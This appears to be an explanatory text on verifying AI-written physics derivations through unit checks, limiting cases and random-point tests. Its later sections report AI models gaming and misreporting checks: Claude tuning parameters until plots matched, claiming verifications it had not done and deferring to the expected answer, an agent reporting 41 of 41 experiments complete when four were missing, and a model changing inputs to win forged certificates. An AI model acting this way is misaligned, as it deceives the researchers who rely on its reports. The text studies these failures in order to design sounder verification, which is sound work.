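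For the pure-number couplings, physicists get a similar test by leaving c = 1 but restoring ħ. The common couplings then have units that are powers of ħ^(−1/2), which can be counted like powers of length. *The Composite Nambu-Goldstone Higgs* (2015) applies this test to two particles scattering off each other. The electric charge e counts as one power, and the coupling λ of the Higgs particle to itself counts as two. At leading order, the scattering amplitude, whose square gives the probability, may therefore contain λ or e², but a sum such as λ + e must be wrong. Each further order of approximation brings a factor of ħ and so two more powers of the couplings. The next order can therefore contain λ², λe² and e⁴, but a term in e³ is wrong at either order.

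The usual check in natural units can miss a missing coupling, even one that changes the result a great deal. *ACT stands for Awkward Cosmology Theories* (2026) estimates the energy density that drives inflation, a brief and very fast expansion of the early universe, as M⁴/g², where M is a mass and g a coupling. M⁴ alone has the right power of mass and would pass the check, but if g were 0.01, it would be too small by a factor of 10,000.

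Physicists make such slips too. *Beyond Amplitudes' Positivity and the Fate of Massive Gravity* (2017) examines theories in which the particle that carries gravity has a small mass m. Physicists commonly described the energy at which these theories break down by a scale whose cube is m² times the Planck mass, a fixed mass built from ħ, c and G. That product has the correct units of mass cubed, but counting couplings showed that the scale was missing one, so it could not alone mark a physical threshold.

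Like the ordinary unit check, the count cannot detect a wrong dimensionless factor.

### Software for unit checks

Programs have checked units in ordinary code for years. Allen cites one that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. Newer tools apply the same rules to what language models write, and they differ in which part of the work they check.

AI Buckingham, Cheng and colleagues' system, checks the table of symbols. A language model reads a description of a problem, lists the quantities and gives each one an exponent vector. The system looks up each quantity in a collection of 247 entries drawn from the literature, and a second model compares the vectors with the entries. If they conflict, the first model can revise its answer. Cheng and colleagues tested this on ten problems with three small models, in 200 trials each. A trial succeeded if the quantities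 and their vectors were right and passed the review.

| Model that wrote the table | Success at first | Success after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

GPT-4o mini made the crude error of giving a temperature difference the dimension of time, perhaps because both are written with the letter T. Both older models mishandled the integral of a squared velocity over a distance, which is also easy to do by hand. In some trials they left out the length that the integration adds. Even GPT-5 mini treated η as magnetic diffusivity in a problem where η stood for electrical resistivity, and the retrieved definition helped correct this.

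The large gain for GPT-4o mini does not show how much the collection itself contributed, because GPT-5 mini did the reviewing in every trial, giving the weaker models a stronger reviewer, and Cheng and colleagues did not test a review without the entries. The review also caused some failures. In six of the 31 trials that still failed at the end, every initial vector was right, but the reviewer's corrections and citations did not pass the system's consistency checks.

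*Neuro-symbolic PRM* checks the steps instead. Its program compares units with Pint, a free Python library that treats J and kg·m²/s² as equal, so a correct step does not fail because of how the model wrote its units. The method needs numbers at every step, so it suits textbook exercises better than symbolic derivations. It also relies on a small model to extract the given quantities from the question. That model extracted all of them correctly in 95.2% of cases, and in the rest the check starts from a faulty table of quantities.

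The experiments in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* do not isolate the effect of comparing units. On mathematics problems that took more than four steps, the share of silent failures, in which flawed reasoning runs without any error message, was 21% when the model wrote ordinary Python and 5% with the full system. Unit checks can explain little of this improvement, because these were competition mathematics problems, which seldom involve units. The full system also checked arithmetic and used a trained model to choose between steps. On science problems, adding the program to that trained model raised scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, but this gain combines the effects of checking arithmetic, data types and units.

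The unit comparison misses errors that leave the units unchanged. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* generated 140,000 wrong steps that the program would accept, to train the model that chooses between steps. Some were made by replacing a quantity with another that has the same units, such as a final velocity with an initial one, and recalculating the result. Every such step passes the unit comparison, for the same reason that g/h passed in the water-wave formula.

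When a solution is reported to have "passed a unit check", a language model may have made that judgment instead of a program that compares units. In *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow scientific instructions, a program compares the units when the solution states them. If the program cannot apply its rule or read the answer, a language model decides. A verifier who relies on such a tool should find out which one gave the verdict.

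The clearest figures on how many formulas unit rules exclude come from equation search (symbolic regression), in which a program looks for a formula that fits a set of data. Tenachi and colleagues applied the rules while their program was writing each candidate. In a small demonstration, the program had to build a formula for a velocity from a starting velocity, a length and a time, using addition, division and cosines. Of the 268 candidates with at most five symbols, only 6 had the right units, so the rules removed 98%.

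Baig and Gillani (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, report a lower share for a larger test. Across 133 physical and biological systems, their rules removed 71.3% of candidates on average before any comparison with data. A language model proposes the candidates, and during training it receives no reward for any that break the rules. Without the rules, the program found the exact equation for 66.2% of systems instead of 83.7%, and the search took 4.2 times as long.

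These results cover symmetry rules as well as units. Baig and Gillani attribute most of the 71.3% to units but give no separate figure for them. The attribution is hard to reconcile with their method, which first rescales all variables to pure numbers. After that, unit rules cannot reject anything unless the program keeps a record of the original units.

The 98% and 71.3% figures describe formulas that a program assembled from a list of symbols, including many formulas that no physicist would write down. They are not detection rates for derivations written by AI models. Judging by GPT-5 mini's first attempts, a strong model seldom gets the units wrong, so a far larger share of its wrong formulas than of the program's will have the right units.

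## Checking limiting cases

A limiting-case check tests the relation among the dimensionless groups, which units don't determine, so it can catch errors that a dimensional check misses, such as a wrong factor of 2. It also takes more judgement, because the verifier has to decide which limits to take and what the formula should give in each.

### The procedure

1. List the dimensionless groups and rewrite the formula in terms of them.
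2. Send each group to zero and to infinity, and look for special values at which the problem becomes simpler.
3. For each case, work out the expected result without using the formula, and write it down.
4. Take the limit of the formula, keep the largest term, and compare it with the expected result, including the number in front.

The first step uses dimensionless groups because a quantity with units is large or small only compared with something else. A drag coefficient of 0.01 kg/s hardly affects a 10 kg body that falls for one second, but it dominates the motion of a 1 g body over the same time.

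The third step needs knowledge that doesn't come from the formula. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a block that slides down a slope with acceleration g(sin α − μ cos α), where α is the angle of the slope and μ is the coefficient of friction. At 27° the formula gives a number, but nobody knows whether it is right without measuring the acceleration. At 90° the slope is a vertical wall. Nothing presses the block against it, so there is no friction and the acceleration must be g.

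The procedure also works on intermediate results, and *Units, limits, and symmetries*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, recommends it for the important ones as well as for final answers.

### A falling body with drag

Suppose that a model derives the speed of a body of mass m that falls from rest against a drag force bv:

v = (mg/b)(1 − exp(−bt/m)).

This is Morin's formula from earlier, with α = b/m and the downward direction now positive. The five quantities v, m, g, b and t form two dimensionless groups, bv/(mg) and bt/m. With s = bt/m, the formula becomes bv/(mg) = 1 − e^(−s), so the limits to take are s → 0 and s → ∞.

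The formula again passes both checks. It gives free fall, v = gt, when s is small, and the steady speed mg/b when s is large.

Weak drag, a heavy body and a short fall all make s small, so if a model's output lists successful checks for b → 0, m → ∞ and t → 0, they count as a single test.

Suppose the model had written exp(−2bt/m) instead. The speed would still start at zero, rise steadily and level off at mg/b, so the formula would have the right trend and pass the long-time limit. But for small t it would give 2gt, twice the speed of free fall. A verifier who checked only that the speed is zero at t = 0 would miss the error.

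The faulty formula comes from writing ½m instead of m in front of the acceleration in Newton's law. This mistake has no effect at long times, when there is no acceleration, but it has a large effect early in the fall, when drag is still small and the acceleration term balances almost all of the weight.

If a formula is too complicated to expand by hand, the verifier can put in numbers. The table gives the speed divided by gt, which should approach 1 as s shrinks.

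| s = bt/m | Correct formula | With exp(−2bt/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.813 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.980 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1.998 |

Checking several values of s is better than checking one extremely small value. At s = 10⁻¹⁷, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 1 − e^(−s) to zero, so even the correct formula seems to fail.

The verifier can also compare the next-order term. Early in the fall, v is about gt, so drag reduces the acceleration by about bgt/m. Over a time t this reduces the speed by bgt²/(2m), and expanding the correct formula one term further gives the same correction. A formula that is correct in every limit can still be wrong between them.

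### Informative and uninformative limits

Hofmann and colleagues point out that the limit g → ∞ is allowed in the drag problem but reveals little. The speed becomes infinite, as it should in infinitely strong gravity. But units alone require v to equal mg/b times some function of the dimensionless group bt/m, which does not contain g. Any formula with the right units will therefore give an infinite speed, provided that the function is positive.

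A limit is informative if the mistakes a model might plausibly make would change the result there. One can estimate this by putting some mistakes into the formula on purpose:

| Mistake | g → ∞ | Long times | Small bt/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−2bt/m) | passes | passes | fails: 2gt |
| 2b instead of b throughout | passes | fails: mg/(2b) | passes |
| 2mg/b in front | passes | fails: 2mg/b | fails: 2gt |
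| exp(+bt/m) | fails: falls upwards | fails | fails: −gt |

The first two rows show why checking one limit is not enough. Doubling b doesn't change the free-fall limit, because free fall has no drag, but it halves the final speed.

The course notes from MIT have an example with a sharper contrast. A force F₀e^(−γt), which fades at a rate γ, pushes a particle of mass m. The force moves the particle by

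(F₀/γm)t + (F₀/γ²m)(e^(−γt) − 1).

If F₀ goes to zero, so does the displacement. This is correct, but it would still happen if the model had got either coefficient wrong, because both terms contain F₀. Taking m to infinity is the same test, because F₀ and m are the only quantities whose units include mass, so they must appear as F₀/m.

The limit γ → 0 is a much stricter check. The force no longer fades, so the displacement must be F₀t²/(2m), the school formula for constant acceleration. Both terms of the formula become infinite in this limit, but replacing e^(−γt) with 1 − γt + γ²t²/2 shows that the infinite parts cancel and leave F₀t²/(2m). If the model had doubled only the second term, the infinite parts would not cancel. If it had doubled both terms, they would cancel but leave F₀t²/m, which has the right form but is twice as large as it should be.

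Some limits do not exist, or depend on the order in which one takes them, so a correct formula can appear to fail the check.

### Special values

Sometimes the most useful test is at an ordinary value in the middle of the range. Suppose that the falling body starts with a downward speed v₀. With τ = m/b, its speed is

v = gτ + (v₀ − gτ)e^(−t/τ).

The problem now has another dimensionless group, v₀/(gτ). When it equals 1, the body starts at its terminal speed and drag balances weight from the beginning, so the speed should never change.

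A faulty version of the formula, gτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + v₀e^(−2t/τ), passes several checks. It gives v₀ at the start and gτ at long times, becomes v₀ + gt when the drag vanishes, and reduces to the correct formula for a body dropped from rest. But if v₀ = gτ, drag balances gravity and the speed should stay constant, whereas this formula makes it fall to three quarters of gτ and then recover. Sending g to zero would also expose the error, but unlike the v₀ = gτ check, it would require the verifier to work out how drag alone slows a body.

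An exercise in the University of Maryland notes has a similar trap. A rocket leaves the Earth's surface at speed v, moving straight up, and the reader must rule out formulas for its maximum height. The formulas depend on the group X = v²R/(GM), where R and M are the Earth's radius and mass. For small X, gravity is nearly constant during the flight, so the height must be v²/(2g), which equals RX/2. At X = 2 the rocket reaches escape speed, so the height must become infinite. The correct formula, RX/(2 − X), passes both tests.

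One of the wrong candidates, RX|1 − X|/(2 − X), also passes both checks, even with the right coefficients, but it gives a height of zero at X = 1. The verifier can reject it without knowing the right height there, because a faster rocket must rise higher than a slower one. Another candidate, RX²/(2 − X), goes to zero and to infinity in the right places, but for small X it gives RX²/2 instead of RX/2.

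### How people choose limits

Hofmann and colleagues compare six ways of examining an equation by how much each leaves the user to decide. They call dimensional analysis "mostly algorithmic" because the user only has to look up the units. To check a limiting case, the user has to choose the limit, and cannot tell from the formula alone which one will be informative. Some formulas have few useful limits. For the block on a slope, they name the vertical slope and the frictionless one, and say that there are not many more.

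They also surveyed 31 physicists at the University of Göttingen, from doctoral candidates to professors, about five of the six methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents rated the difficulty for students at 0.51 for limits and 0.30 for units. This was the only significant difference between two individual methods in the survey (p = 0.03). These ratings are opinions from one faculty, not measured error rates, but classroom studies have found a similar pattern. In *Uptake of solution checks by undergraduate physics students*, Sikorski, White and Landay (2017) found that every student in an advanced course on electricity and magnetism could check an answer in several ways, and that they turned most readily to units.

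Many beginners do not know that limits can serve as a check. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don’t do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed eleven introductory students, and none of them tried a special case, although six were taking a course whose homework instructions suggested it. Lenz and Gire report in *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis* that when the interviewers later asked the students whether they knew what a limiting or special case was, nine did not remember it and two thought it sounded familiar. *Introductory student interpretation of validity checks of expressions* reports on 214 written answers to a question about how to check a formula for a block on a ramp. Most students proposed deriving the formula again or consulting an authority.

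Students who know how to check limiting cases still have trouble choosing useful ones. Gire, Emigh and colleagues developed a mechanics course around such checks at Oregon State University. They say that most of their students can evaluate a formula at a special value and interpret the result, but some have to learn how to pick a good value. Hahn, Emigh and colleagues (2017) analysed homework from the same course. Hofmann and colleagues cite that homework as evidence that learners often choose cases that are correct but unrevealing, like g → ∞.

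A limiting-case check can also use the wrong variable. *Student difficulties with Boundary Conditions in electrodynamics* (2015) describes students who struggled to judge whether their formulas for reflected and transmitted waves had sensible limits, and recommends practice in taking limits in the appropriate variable. For light striking a glass surface head-on, for example, the useful variable is the ratio of the refractive indices on the two sides. When this ratio equals 1, there is no optical boundary, so the reflection must vanish.

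*Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics* examined student homework and found that few students who took a limit went on to judge whether their answer was right. A verifier can avoid this by recording the expected result, the formula's result and a verdict for every limit. The same record helps when a model reports its own checks, since a statement like "the limits behave sensibly" omits the limits taken and the results expected. Whether the model or the verifier should choose the limits is a separate problem.

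Teaching seems to help with these difficulties. In a case study, *Drawing physical insight from mathematics via extreme case reasoning*, Eichenlaub, Hemingway and Redish (2016) saw novices quickly learn to use extreme cases well. White and Sikorski argue in *Student Learning and Limiting Case Analysis* that students benefit partly because there is no fixed recipe, and that checking limits develops problem-solving skill more than checking units does. None of these studies had people check derivations by AI models, but Hofmann and colleagues expect the skill to matter more as models produce formulas that their users have not worked out themselves.

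### When the limit is missing

It hardly matters whether the model has checked the limits of a short formula, because the verifier can do it in minutes. In research, taking a limit can be a whole project, and the verifier may have only what the derivation provides. The absence of an important limit is evidence against the result. Suppose that half of all such derivations are correct, and that the limit appears in 90% of the correct ones but only 50% of the wrong ones. A derivation without it then has only a one-in-six chance of being correct. These numbers are invented, but a missing limit lowers the chance that a derivation is correct whenever correct derivations are more likely than wrong ones to include it.

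Quantum gravity is an extreme case because physicists have almost no data to test a theory of it. They do know that any such theory must agree with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in the classical limit, where ħ goes to zero and quantum effects become negligible.

In November 2026, the Stanford physicist Chandrasekaran proposed a quantum theory of gravity in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026). Chandrasekaran developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. Within days of the paper's appearance, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim published a critique, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), which suggests three quick checks for any paper of this kind: whether the theory gets the entropy of a black hole by counting its microscopic states, whether it has the symmetry of general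 relativity, and whether it reduces to general relativity in the classical limit. Oppenheim concludes that the paper establishes none of the three.

The paper's final section does argue for the classical limit, however, in two main steps. Chandrasekaran starts from a quantum state concentrated around one classical configuration, with uncertainties that shrink as ħ goes to zero. The average values then follow the path given by the classical Hamiltonian, the quantity that generates change over time. Next, Chandrasekaran uses the fact that shifting the fields inside a region does not change the theory's predictions. This invariance requires the action, the quantity from which physicists derive a theory's equations, to be stationary along the path, and Einstein's equations follow. The paper then goes to the next order in ħ, where fluctuations of the gravitational field act back on the average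 field.

The first step needs a quantum operator for the Hamiltonian, and Oppenheim objects that the paper never constructs one. Chandrasekaran obtains the operator from a general rule for turning classical quantities into quantum ones, so the dispute is over whether that rule yields a well-defined operator here. If it does not, the argument shows only what the limit would be if the theory existed.

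Arriving at Einstein's equations does not settle the matter, because the second step would return the equations of whatever action one started from, and Chandrasekaran started from the action of general relativity. It is uncertain whether there is a quantum theory whose states behave as the first step assumes. Oppenheim notes that nothing guarantees this when one turns a classical theory into a quantum one. Chandrasekaran applies a similar standard to loop quantum gravity, an older approach, and lists recovering Einstein's equations among its open problems.

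The paper also finds that, for large black holes of fixed mass, the first quantum correction to the entropy contains a logarithm with the coefficient 106/45, which Ashoke Sen had obtained by another method. A wrong derivation is much less likely to produce 106/45 by accident than to produce a correction of the right general form. Oppenheim replies that the paper relies on an older argument instead of counting states. The more assumptions the two calculations share, the weaker this match is as evidence.

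Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list known obstacles to this way of quantising gravity and compare the paper with each. They found 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim, who works on a rival theory, has not checked every detail of the agents' work. A reader can pursue the third check without accepting their whole list, by looking for an explicit construction of the Hamiltonian operator and then a calculation of its classical limit.

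## Who should choose the limiting cases

Oppenheim's three tests were chosen by a critic after Chandrasekaran had committed to a result. More often, the model picks the limits for its own formula and reports that the formula passes them. Who chose a limit matters a great deal if the formula passes it, but not if it fails.

Take a thin uniform rod of mass m and length L that turns about a pivot at a distance a from one end. Its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning, is the sum over all its pieces of mass times squared distance from the pivot. An arm of length s contributes ms³/(3L), so the two arms together give

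I = (m/3L)[(L − a)³ + a³] = m(L² − 3La + 3a²)/3.

Suppose a model is deriving the moment of inertia of a uniform rod of mass m and length L, pivoted a distance a from one end. It expands (L − a)³ with 2s where the 3s belong and gets I = m(L² − 2La + 2a²)/3. It then checks the formula with the pivot at each end, a = 0 and a = L, and gets the correct value, mL²/3, both times. The units are also right, and so is the symmetry, because the formula gives the same result whichever end one measures from. Checking a pivot in the middle would have revealed the error, since the formula gives mL²/6 there, twice the correct value of mL²/12.

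The model may have chosen these limits without meaning to hide an error. The ends of the range are the obvious places to check, and the wrong terms happen to vanish or cancel there. A model may also have tried these limits while deriving the formula and revised it until they came out right. Repeating those tests will not find any error that remains, because it has already passed them.

### Random points and chosen points

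With x = a/L, the faulty formula exceeds the correct one by mL²x(1 − x)/3. The difference is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so almost any other pivot would have exposed the error.

The same reasoning works for all polynomials. The difference between two different polynomials of degree at most d is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. Each value r at which it vanishes contributes a factor (x − r), and it can have at most d such factors. The claimed and true answers therefore agree at no more than d points. A verifier who draws one point at random from N different values misses the error with probability at most d/N.

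For d = 20 and N = 1,000,000, that is 20/1,000,000, or one in 50,000. An author who picks the points can do much worse, on purpose or by accident:

| Points tested | Chance that a wrong formula of degree 20 passes |
|---|---|
| 1, drawn at random from 1,000,000 | at most 1 in 50,000 |
| 2, drawn independently | at most 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Up to 20, chosen by the author | can be 100% |
| 21 different ones, chosen by anyone | 0 |

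The last row means that the author's choice stops mattering once there are enough points. With several variables, though, a very large number of points is needed. The difference x² − y, for instance, vanishes at infinitely many points. To be certain, one would have to test a grid of (d + 1)ⁿ points for n variables, which is about four million for d = 20 and n = 5.

Random points avoid this problem. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, proved in *Schwartz-Zippel Lemma, Perfect Matching* (Oveis Gharan, 2025), the bound d/N still holds for any number of variables if the verifier draws each one independently from the same N values. In the proof, let k be the highest power of one of the variables, and let q be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies this power. Since q has degree at most d − k, random values make it zero with probability at most (d − k)/N. If q is not zero, a polynomial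 of degree k in the first variable remains, and it is zero for at most k of the N values. The two bounds, (d − k)/N and k/N, add up to d/N.

The Schwartz of the Schwartz-Zippel lemma is the mathematician Jack Schwartz, not the physicist Matthew Schwartz who worked with Claude. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published a version of the lemma in 1978, before Schwartz and Zippel. Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that he and DeMillo wanted it for testing programs.

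Oveis Gharan warns that the argument breaks down if an adversary chooses some of the values, because the adversary can make the polynomial zero whatever the last variable is. In physics, a limit can hide an error even when no adversary chose it, as when the free-fall limit hid the doubled drag coefficient. Physicists like such limits because they remove the hard part of the problem, but checking them then misses any mistakes in that part.

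The argument also assumes that the verifier can find the right value at a random point. This is easy for the rod. At a randomly drawn a = 0.3172L, the faulty formula gives 0.1889mL², while dividing the rod into 1,000 pieces and summing their contributions by computer gives 0.1167mL². Pozsgay and Vona's comparison with exactly computed energies of short spin chains is the same kind of test. If no such calculation is possible, the verifier can only test the few limits where the answer is already known, and the bound d/N no longer applies. If a wrong formula fails just one of five known limits, a verifier who tests one of them at random has a one in five chance of catching the error.

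### Answers that are not polynomials

Many formulas in physics are ratios of polynomials, and the argument changes little for them. Two ratios P/Q and R/S are equal when the polynomial PS − QR is zero. If all four polynomials have degree at most 10, PS − QR has degree at most 20, and the numbers in the table hold as long as the verifier avoids points where a denominator is zero.

Exponentials and sines have no degree, so there is no d to put into the bound. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof of a weaker result that still applies: a real analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. A random real number would therefore expose the error with probability 1. But computers draw from a finite list, which may contain only points where the formulas agree. Two formulas that differ by sin(πx) agree at every whole number,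 so a verifier who draws whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 will never tell them apart.

Rounding can also hide a difference between formulas. For the falling body, the correct formula contains e^(−s) and the faulty one e^(−2s), where s = bt/m. Beyond about s = 37, both terms are so small that the two formulas give the same speed in ordinary computer arithmetic. If the verifier drew s evenly between 0 and 1,000,000, the test would miss the error more than 99.99% of the time. If it drew s between 0.1 and 10, the test would always catch the error, provided that the comparison keeps six or more digits.

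Absolute values cause a different problem, because x and |x| are equal for every positive x. A message on the website of Maxima, a free computer algebra program, describes someone using the program's random test on x − |x|. The test tried only one random whole number below 1,000, in this case 885. A negative number would have shown the difference.

Monagan's *Improving "testeq"* describes a similar command in the program Maple. The command substitutes random numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a prime, which removes the rounding problem. It works for exponentials but could not properly handle square roots and trigonometric functions. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide, for every expression built from exponentials, sines and absolute values, whether it equals zero.

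For a formula that is not a polynomial, a verifier should draw several test points, avoid whole numbers, include both signs where the physics allows, and stay in the range where every term is large enough to affect the result.

### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

The fullest account of a model choosing its own checks in a research derivation is Schwartz's March 2026 essay about supervising Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. The derivation concerned the C-parameter, which measures the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. It is 0 if all the particles fly along one line and 1 if they fly out evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most C = 3/4, when they share the energy equally and separate at 120°, so higher values require a fourth particle. At C = 3/4, called the Sudakov shoulder, the simplest approximation drops suddenly to zero, and the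 next one grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. Physicists fix this by resummation, which adds up the troublesome terms from all orders of the approximation.

Schwartz chose a problem whose every step an expert could check, and gave Claude only text prompts. After three days, Claude had finished 65 of its 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft with plots that agreed with a computer simulation. Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In a later plot, Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because the variations looked too large, and then smoothed the curve.

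Claude's reports of its own checks were no more reliable. Schwartz writes that it "says 'verified' when it hasn't actually checked". One test was to expand the resummed formula in powers of the coupling and compare the result with the ordinary fixed-order calculation, which stops at a given power. When asked to do this, Claude repeatedly produced verification documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. One document stated that the coefficients had been constructed to satisfy a consistency condition, so it assumed the agreement it was supposed to test.

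Another check passed for a trivial reason. When the Sudakov factor, which carries the effect of the resummation, equals 1, the resummed result has to go back to the singular part of the fixed-order formula. Claude had simplified the code to

resummed result = singular part × Sudakov factor.

When the Sudakov factor is 1, the formula correctly reduces to the singular part. But the square of the Sudakov factor would also pass this check, as would any other factor that becomes 1 in the same limit. After hours of debugging, Claude admitted that its formula was not the actual physics.

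Schwartz found that Claude did not know what to check, and so named the standard tests. One was renormalization-group invariance. The calculation splits the collision into parts at different energies, and the physicist chooses the energy that separates them. This choice is arbitrary, so its effects on the parts must cancel in the prediction, up to the accuracy of the calculation. Another test was to check fixed-order limits. Each of these checks revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes on each, while a student who did not know how to do them might have taken two weeks.

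The final paper, Schwartz (2026), *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, includes an informative fixed-order limit. It compares the new formula with earlier work by Catani and Webber, who found that the largest term just above the shoulder is proportional to ln²(C − 3/4), with the coefficient 2C_F + C_A. The constants C_F = 4/3 and C_A = 3 measure how strongly quarks and gluons radiate, so the coefficient is 17/3, and the resummed formula gives the same value.

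The next term also agrees once the change of variable is taken into account. The older result contains an extra 2(2C_F + C_A) ln(8/3). The new formula uses c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), so ln c equals ln(C − 3/4) + ln(8/3), and squaring this produces the extra piece. Like the 106/45 in Chandrasekaran's paper, two matching coefficients are hard to get by luck, whereas almost any formula passes a test in which the whole factor is 1.

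This was one project with one model, and Schwartz did not rerun it to see whether Claude would have found the bugs with more prompting but no named checks. Claude Opus 4.5 is also several generations old. The named checks also missed a wrong factorization formula and a stray log(4π), which Schwartz still had to track down. Still, the account suggests that by late 2025 running a check already took little effort, and that the expert's main contribution was knowing which one to run.

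### How well models choose

Tests of earlier models have had mixed results. In *PhySense*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 380 problems they had written, which a physicist can solve quickly with a principle such as symmetry or dimensional analysis. In one problem, a uniformly charged square plate lies flat, and the model has to pick the points where the electric field is equally strong in the x and y directions. By symmetry, these include every listed point with x = y. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up a double integral and chose two points, one of them above the middle of an edge. That point is wrong because the horizontal field there is perpendicular to the edge, so only one of the two components is zero.

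Xu and colleagues also tried telling the models which principle to use. The right-hand columns below show one group of about 20 problems, in which the model had to recognise that small extra terms could be ignored. Of the problems in the benchmark, this group is closest to choosing a limiting case.

| Model | All problems, no hint | All problems, with hint | Small extra terms, no hint | Small extra terms, with hint |
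|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.9% | 11.6% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 28.4% | 29.5% | 30% | 65% |
| o4-mini-high | 35.3% | 35.8% | 80% | 70% |

Hints made little difference overall. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models could mostly identify the right principle but applied it wrongly. On the small-terms problems, however, the hint roughly doubled the scores of the two weaker models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 95% without it and rose to 100%. With so few problems, a change of ten points means little, but the two large gains fit Schwartz's experience that naming a check can help. PhySense tests how models solve problems, not how they check answers, and the models it tested are all old now.

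Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, similarly judge that models of that period could analyse a special case when told to, such as a material's magnetic response near absolute zero, but seldom came up with a fruitful one unprompted. Given a system of interacting particles, a physicist might begin by switching off the interaction, but a model usually needed someone to suggest it. Lu and colleagues offer this as an assessment and do not measure how often models propose such cases themselves.

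Newer agents do propose checks, but they accept results too easily. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions suggested by scientists who had worked on those papers. The researchers then read the working records of 64 attempts and found lenient self-verification in 58. In those attempts, the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

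In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then used the list in that script to write a program that checked whether all the experiments had run. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments were missing. A list of limiting cases can have a similar gap. If a model leaves out the answer's dependence on temperature, its list probably won't include the limits of high or low temperature.

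These were computational projects rather than derivations, and the agents differed widely. GPT-6-Astra met every integrity condition on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the other agents had no paper that met them all. However, GPT-6-Astra was also the judge.

Asking a model whether its checks are adequate may not help much. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of rules for an automated credit system, found that models overestimate what a verifier can check. Its rates are imprecise because they rest on only 24 rules, but every model erred in the same direction. The paper recommends running a check to find out what it covers instead of asking the model again.

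None of these studies compares model-proposed with verifier-chosen limits, and no published experiment appears to do so for AI-written derivations. Researchers could run a simple one by taking derivations with known errors, collecting five limits for each from the model that wrote it and five from a physicist who had not seen the model's list, and comparing the detection rates. For now, the preference for verifier-chosen limits is based on the random-point argument and on accounts like Schwartz's.

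### Why ask the model at all

Model-proposed checks are still useful. A model that takes five minutes per limit can work through dozens in the time a person needs for two or three. It may also propose limits the verifier doesn't know, such as a special case solved decades ago in another field's notation. Schwartz found Claude good at combining results from many papers and at suggesting ways to compare the theory with the simulation.

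When a model lists the limiting cases for its own formula, the list comes from the same reasoning as the formula. One remedy is to open a new session, give the model only the problem, and ask for limits with known answers before any derivation exists. The verifier can then confirm the expected results in the literature and pick a few of the limits at random to test. This keeps most of the breadth of a model-written list, and the model can't choose limits because the formula passes them.

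Another option is to let a second model choose the cases. In Morgensztern and colleagues' system, the final reviewer uses its own tools to repeat spot checks of key quantities, and the system withholds the answer until the reviewer approves it. They acknowledge that a review can miss a defect just as the original derivation did. Different models can also make the same mistake. When Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, all three missed the same terms in a few places.

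### A procedure with withheld checks

A verifier can combine the two kinds of check as follows:

1. Before asking for the derivation, write down the known limits and their expected results. Keep at least one of them out of the prompt and out of any file that the model can read.
2. Have the model state its final formula, with the meaning of each symbol and the range where it should hold. Save a copy.
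3. Let the model propose and run its own limits. Record any failure, and record which limits the formula passed.
4. Apply the withheld limit to the saved formula without revealing the expected result.
5. Draw random values for all the parameters and compare the saved formula with an independent numerical calculation.

The model has to commit to its formula before it gets the points, because the bound d/N holds only if the formula does not depend on them. For any 20 points, there is a wrong polynomial of degree 20 that agrees with the right one at all of them. The notes *Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* describe some cryptographic systems that follow the same order. The prover commits to its polynomials before the verifier checks them at random points.

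The expected value should be kept secret because a model may work backwards from it. Schwartz noticed that after enough pressure Claude would give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer. For the rod, a verifier should therefore ask the model what the formula gives at a = L/2, rather than ask it to confirm that the result is mL²/12. Substituting a = L/2 into the saved formula without the model's help is safer still.

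The verifier should also set the inputs. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to produce a design while keeping certain masses constant. The checking tool accepted whatever masses the model submitted, so the model could change them and receive a certificate for a design that was physically correct but solved a different problem. In one test, with an old software bug deliberately restored, this produced forged certificates in 3 of 15 runs. When the tool computed the certified quantities itself, there were none. Similarly, a model asked to evaluate its formula at a = L/2 could report the value for a different pivot. A verifier who does the substitution would not be misled.

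A withheld limit is a new test only if the model has not already used it. Any current model can produce the textbook value for a rod pivoted at its centre, and may have checked its derivation against that value without reporting it. Less familiar limits are better, and random numbers are better still because the model cannot check against them in advance.

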